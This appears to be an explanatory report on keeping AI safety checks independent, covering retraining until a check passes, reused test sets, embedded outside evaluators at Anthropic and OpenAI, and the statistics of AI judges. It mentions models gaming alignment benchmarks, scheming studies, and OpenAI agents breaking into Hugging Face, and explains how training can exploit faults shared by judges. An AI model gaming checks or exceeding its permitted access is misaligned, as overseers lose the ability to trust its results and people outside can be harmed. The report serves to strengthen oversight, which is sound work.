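The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, and they overlap most. Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so combining the three does not close any of the gaps. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only one condition in the table, dangerous generalisation, which may defeat every technique except Scientist AI.

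Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as others. But developers are least likely to pay for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which avoid most of the shared failure conditions. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them.

Dung and Mai based the scores on their judgement of published work, without new experiments, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text sometimes disagree. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Other researchers could choose different conditions, or split one into several, and get a different amount of overlap.

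Even a correct table would not show how likely techniques are to fail together. A mark means only that a technique's chance of failing under a condition is not negligible, so two techniques with the same mark could still fail in different cases. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, the methods most like the checkers in the earlier cases.

### Retraining until a check passes

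A check can lose its independence through use. This can happen when a team retrains a model each time it fails the check and releases the first version that passes, even if the team never trains on the check's verdicts.

Suppose 20% of training set-ups have a fault, such as a flawed reward, that every model trained with them inherits. The check passes every sound model and, by chance, 10% of faulty ones. Each retrained model behaves a little differently, so a faulty set-up gets a new 10% chance of passing each time a model is retrained.

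| Attempts allowed | Faulty set-ups that eventually pass | Faulty share of the set-ups that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 18.0% |

With one attempt, the check reduces the share of faulty set-ups from 20% to 2.4%. With twenty, it barely reduces the share at all, although its accuracy hasn't changed. This happens because all the runs share any fault in the set-up. If each run had a separate 20% chance of being faulty, the faulty share among passing models would stay at 2.4% however many times the model was retrained.

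If a team uses the reasons for each failure to adjust its training, the check may stop being independent sooner. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Using the same check repeatedly can mislead a team even if nobody intends to game it. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues generated data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. When they chose input variables using both the training data and the held-out data, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate on the held-out data. They proposed adding noise to the answers a team gets from the held-out data, and revealing little unless the held-out results differ clearly from the training results.

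Reusing a test set does not always do much harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test, but models that had done better on the old test still did better on the new one. The researchers concluded that years of reuse were probably not the main cause of the drop. However, the teams that had reused these benchmarks were choosing between classifiers, which gives less opportunity to exploit a faulty grader than training a policy to maximise the grader's score.

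Recording every attempt makes a pass easier to interpret. In the example above, sound models always pass on the first attempt, so a model that passes on the twentieth must be faulty. A team can also keep one check for routine development and another that it uses only once, just before release. If the model fails the final check, the team will need a new final check after retraining.

### What outside reviewers can see

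People inside a company may want a model to pass, so an outside reviewer can provide a check that retraining and deadlines influence less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators will see more of this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

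In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

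Apollo Research argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside groups used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the problem arose much earlier in development. Reviewers with access to training records don't have to assume, as testers of a finished model do, that anything dangerous will still be visible at the end.

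The terms of outside reviews vary considerably. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Two of METR's later reviews concern Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report before METR had employee-like access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much more internal evidence.

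| Review | What the reviewers see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic | Only the company's internal report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| METR's later assessment, at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
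| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Can request redactions, and bars results on models used only inside the company |

Reading a company's report can reveal weak reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In May, METR (2026) had found a simpler mistake in an earlier Anthropic report, which counted a missing answer to a survey question as a "no". METR considered that report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

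Such a reading can't reveal an incident that the company's monitors missed, because it won't be in the report. Reviewers with wider access are more likely to find one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the later assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It covered a different risk from Jurkovic and colleagues' review, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of access.

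### What outside reviewers may publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the METR team with employee-like access publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

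This keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete account for a full one, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge their work. Otherwise, she argues, a company could choose an overly friendly evaluator and nobody outside would know.

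Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it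 has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

### What reviewers still share with the company

An outside reviewer who reads a company's transcripts depends on the company having recorded the right things. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets further access, and it must approve the staff who work on site. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, but it can request only records it knows or suspects exist.

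Reviewers may also share the company's methods. Apollo Research previously worked with OpenAI to test its techniques against scheming, and the new study builds on that work. This gives Apollo useful experience, but if the earlier work missed a kind of scheming, the new study could miss it too. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings will mainly go to OpenAI researchers, who will use them to improve safety. If OpenAI changes its training until Goodfire's tools find nothing wrong, those tools will no longer be a held-out check.

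The evaluators also belong to a small community. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access to their models and tokens to run them.

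METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties do not stop it from disagreeing. They are weaker evidence that METR would question an assumption both organisations take for granted. Reviewers from another field, or people harmed by a product, might question more of the assumptions, but many would need time and help to understand the technical evidence.

### The price of independence

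Outside review is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It adds that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

Independent checks also reject more good answers in total than checks that make the same errors. Suppose each of five checks wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and a developer requires an answer to pass them all. If the errors are independent, the developer loses 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the good answers. If all five checks wrongly reject the same answers, it loses only 5%. Keeping a check out of training also prevents the policy from learning from the mistakes that check finds.

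Human labels are often the most reliable check, but they are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can reduce the number needed by having a judge grade a large set of answers and people grade a random sample of them. The developer then uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error and corrects the judge's overall score by that amount.

If the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers and the developer weights its verdicts optimally, then

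labels needed with the judge = labels needed without it × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A judge whose verdicts follow the truth closely leaves people with less to measure.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on this saving in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

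Shared errors reduce the saving. For example, a model answers two-option questions and gets 10% wrong. Measuring its accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 865 human labels. A judge with the same 10% error rate answers each question itself and marks the model's answer wrong if the two differ.

| Which questions the judge gets wrong | Answers the judge marks wrong | Human labels needed |
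|---|---|---|
| Only ones the model gets right | 20% | 480 |
| Independent of the model's errors | 18% | 527 |
| Half of them the same as the model's | 10% | 694 |
| Exactly the same ones as the model | 0% | 865 |

In the first row, half the answers the judge marks wrong really are wrong, which gives ρ² = 0.08² / (0.09 × 0.16) = 0.44. In the last row, the judge makes all the model's mistakes and marks every answer correct, so it saves no labels.

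### When a stronger, related checker is better

By the same calculation, the developer needs fewer labels with a more accurate judge, even if its errors overlap with the model's. If the judge gets only 2% of the questions wrong, and the model also gets all of those wrong, the developer needs about 188 labels, compared with 480 for the weaker judge whose errors never coincide with the model's. Dorner and colleagues' limit does not apply here because the judge is more accurate than the model.

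On a fixed set of answers, a strong checker related to the training judge is certain to be a better addition than a weaker, independent one if its miss rate is below the product of the training judge's and the independent checker's miss rates. Suppose the training judge misses 20% of bad answers and an independent judge misses 30%. Then 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of bad answers would get past both. If a stronger judge from the training judge's own family misses 5%, at most 5% would get past both it and the training judge, however much their errors overlap.

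Training can reverse this result. Suppose the policy learns to exploit a fault that both related judges share, so that the training judge misses 90% of bad answers and the stronger related judge misses 60%. Between 50% and 60% of bad answers then get past both. If the independent judge still misses 30%, only 27% get past both it and the training judge.

A stronger related checker is therefore sensible for grading ordinary outputs that haven't been optimised against a similar judge. It may also be the better source of reward, as Wang found with the strongest judge from the policy's own family. An independent checker becomes more valuable as training optimises harder against the related one, provided it is good enough at the task to recognise mistakes.

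A developer who can't estimate these miss rates can have people review a random sample of the answers that passed. If none of 59 sampled answers is wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passing answers are wrong. These reviewers should judge the answers by what users need, not by the original rubric.
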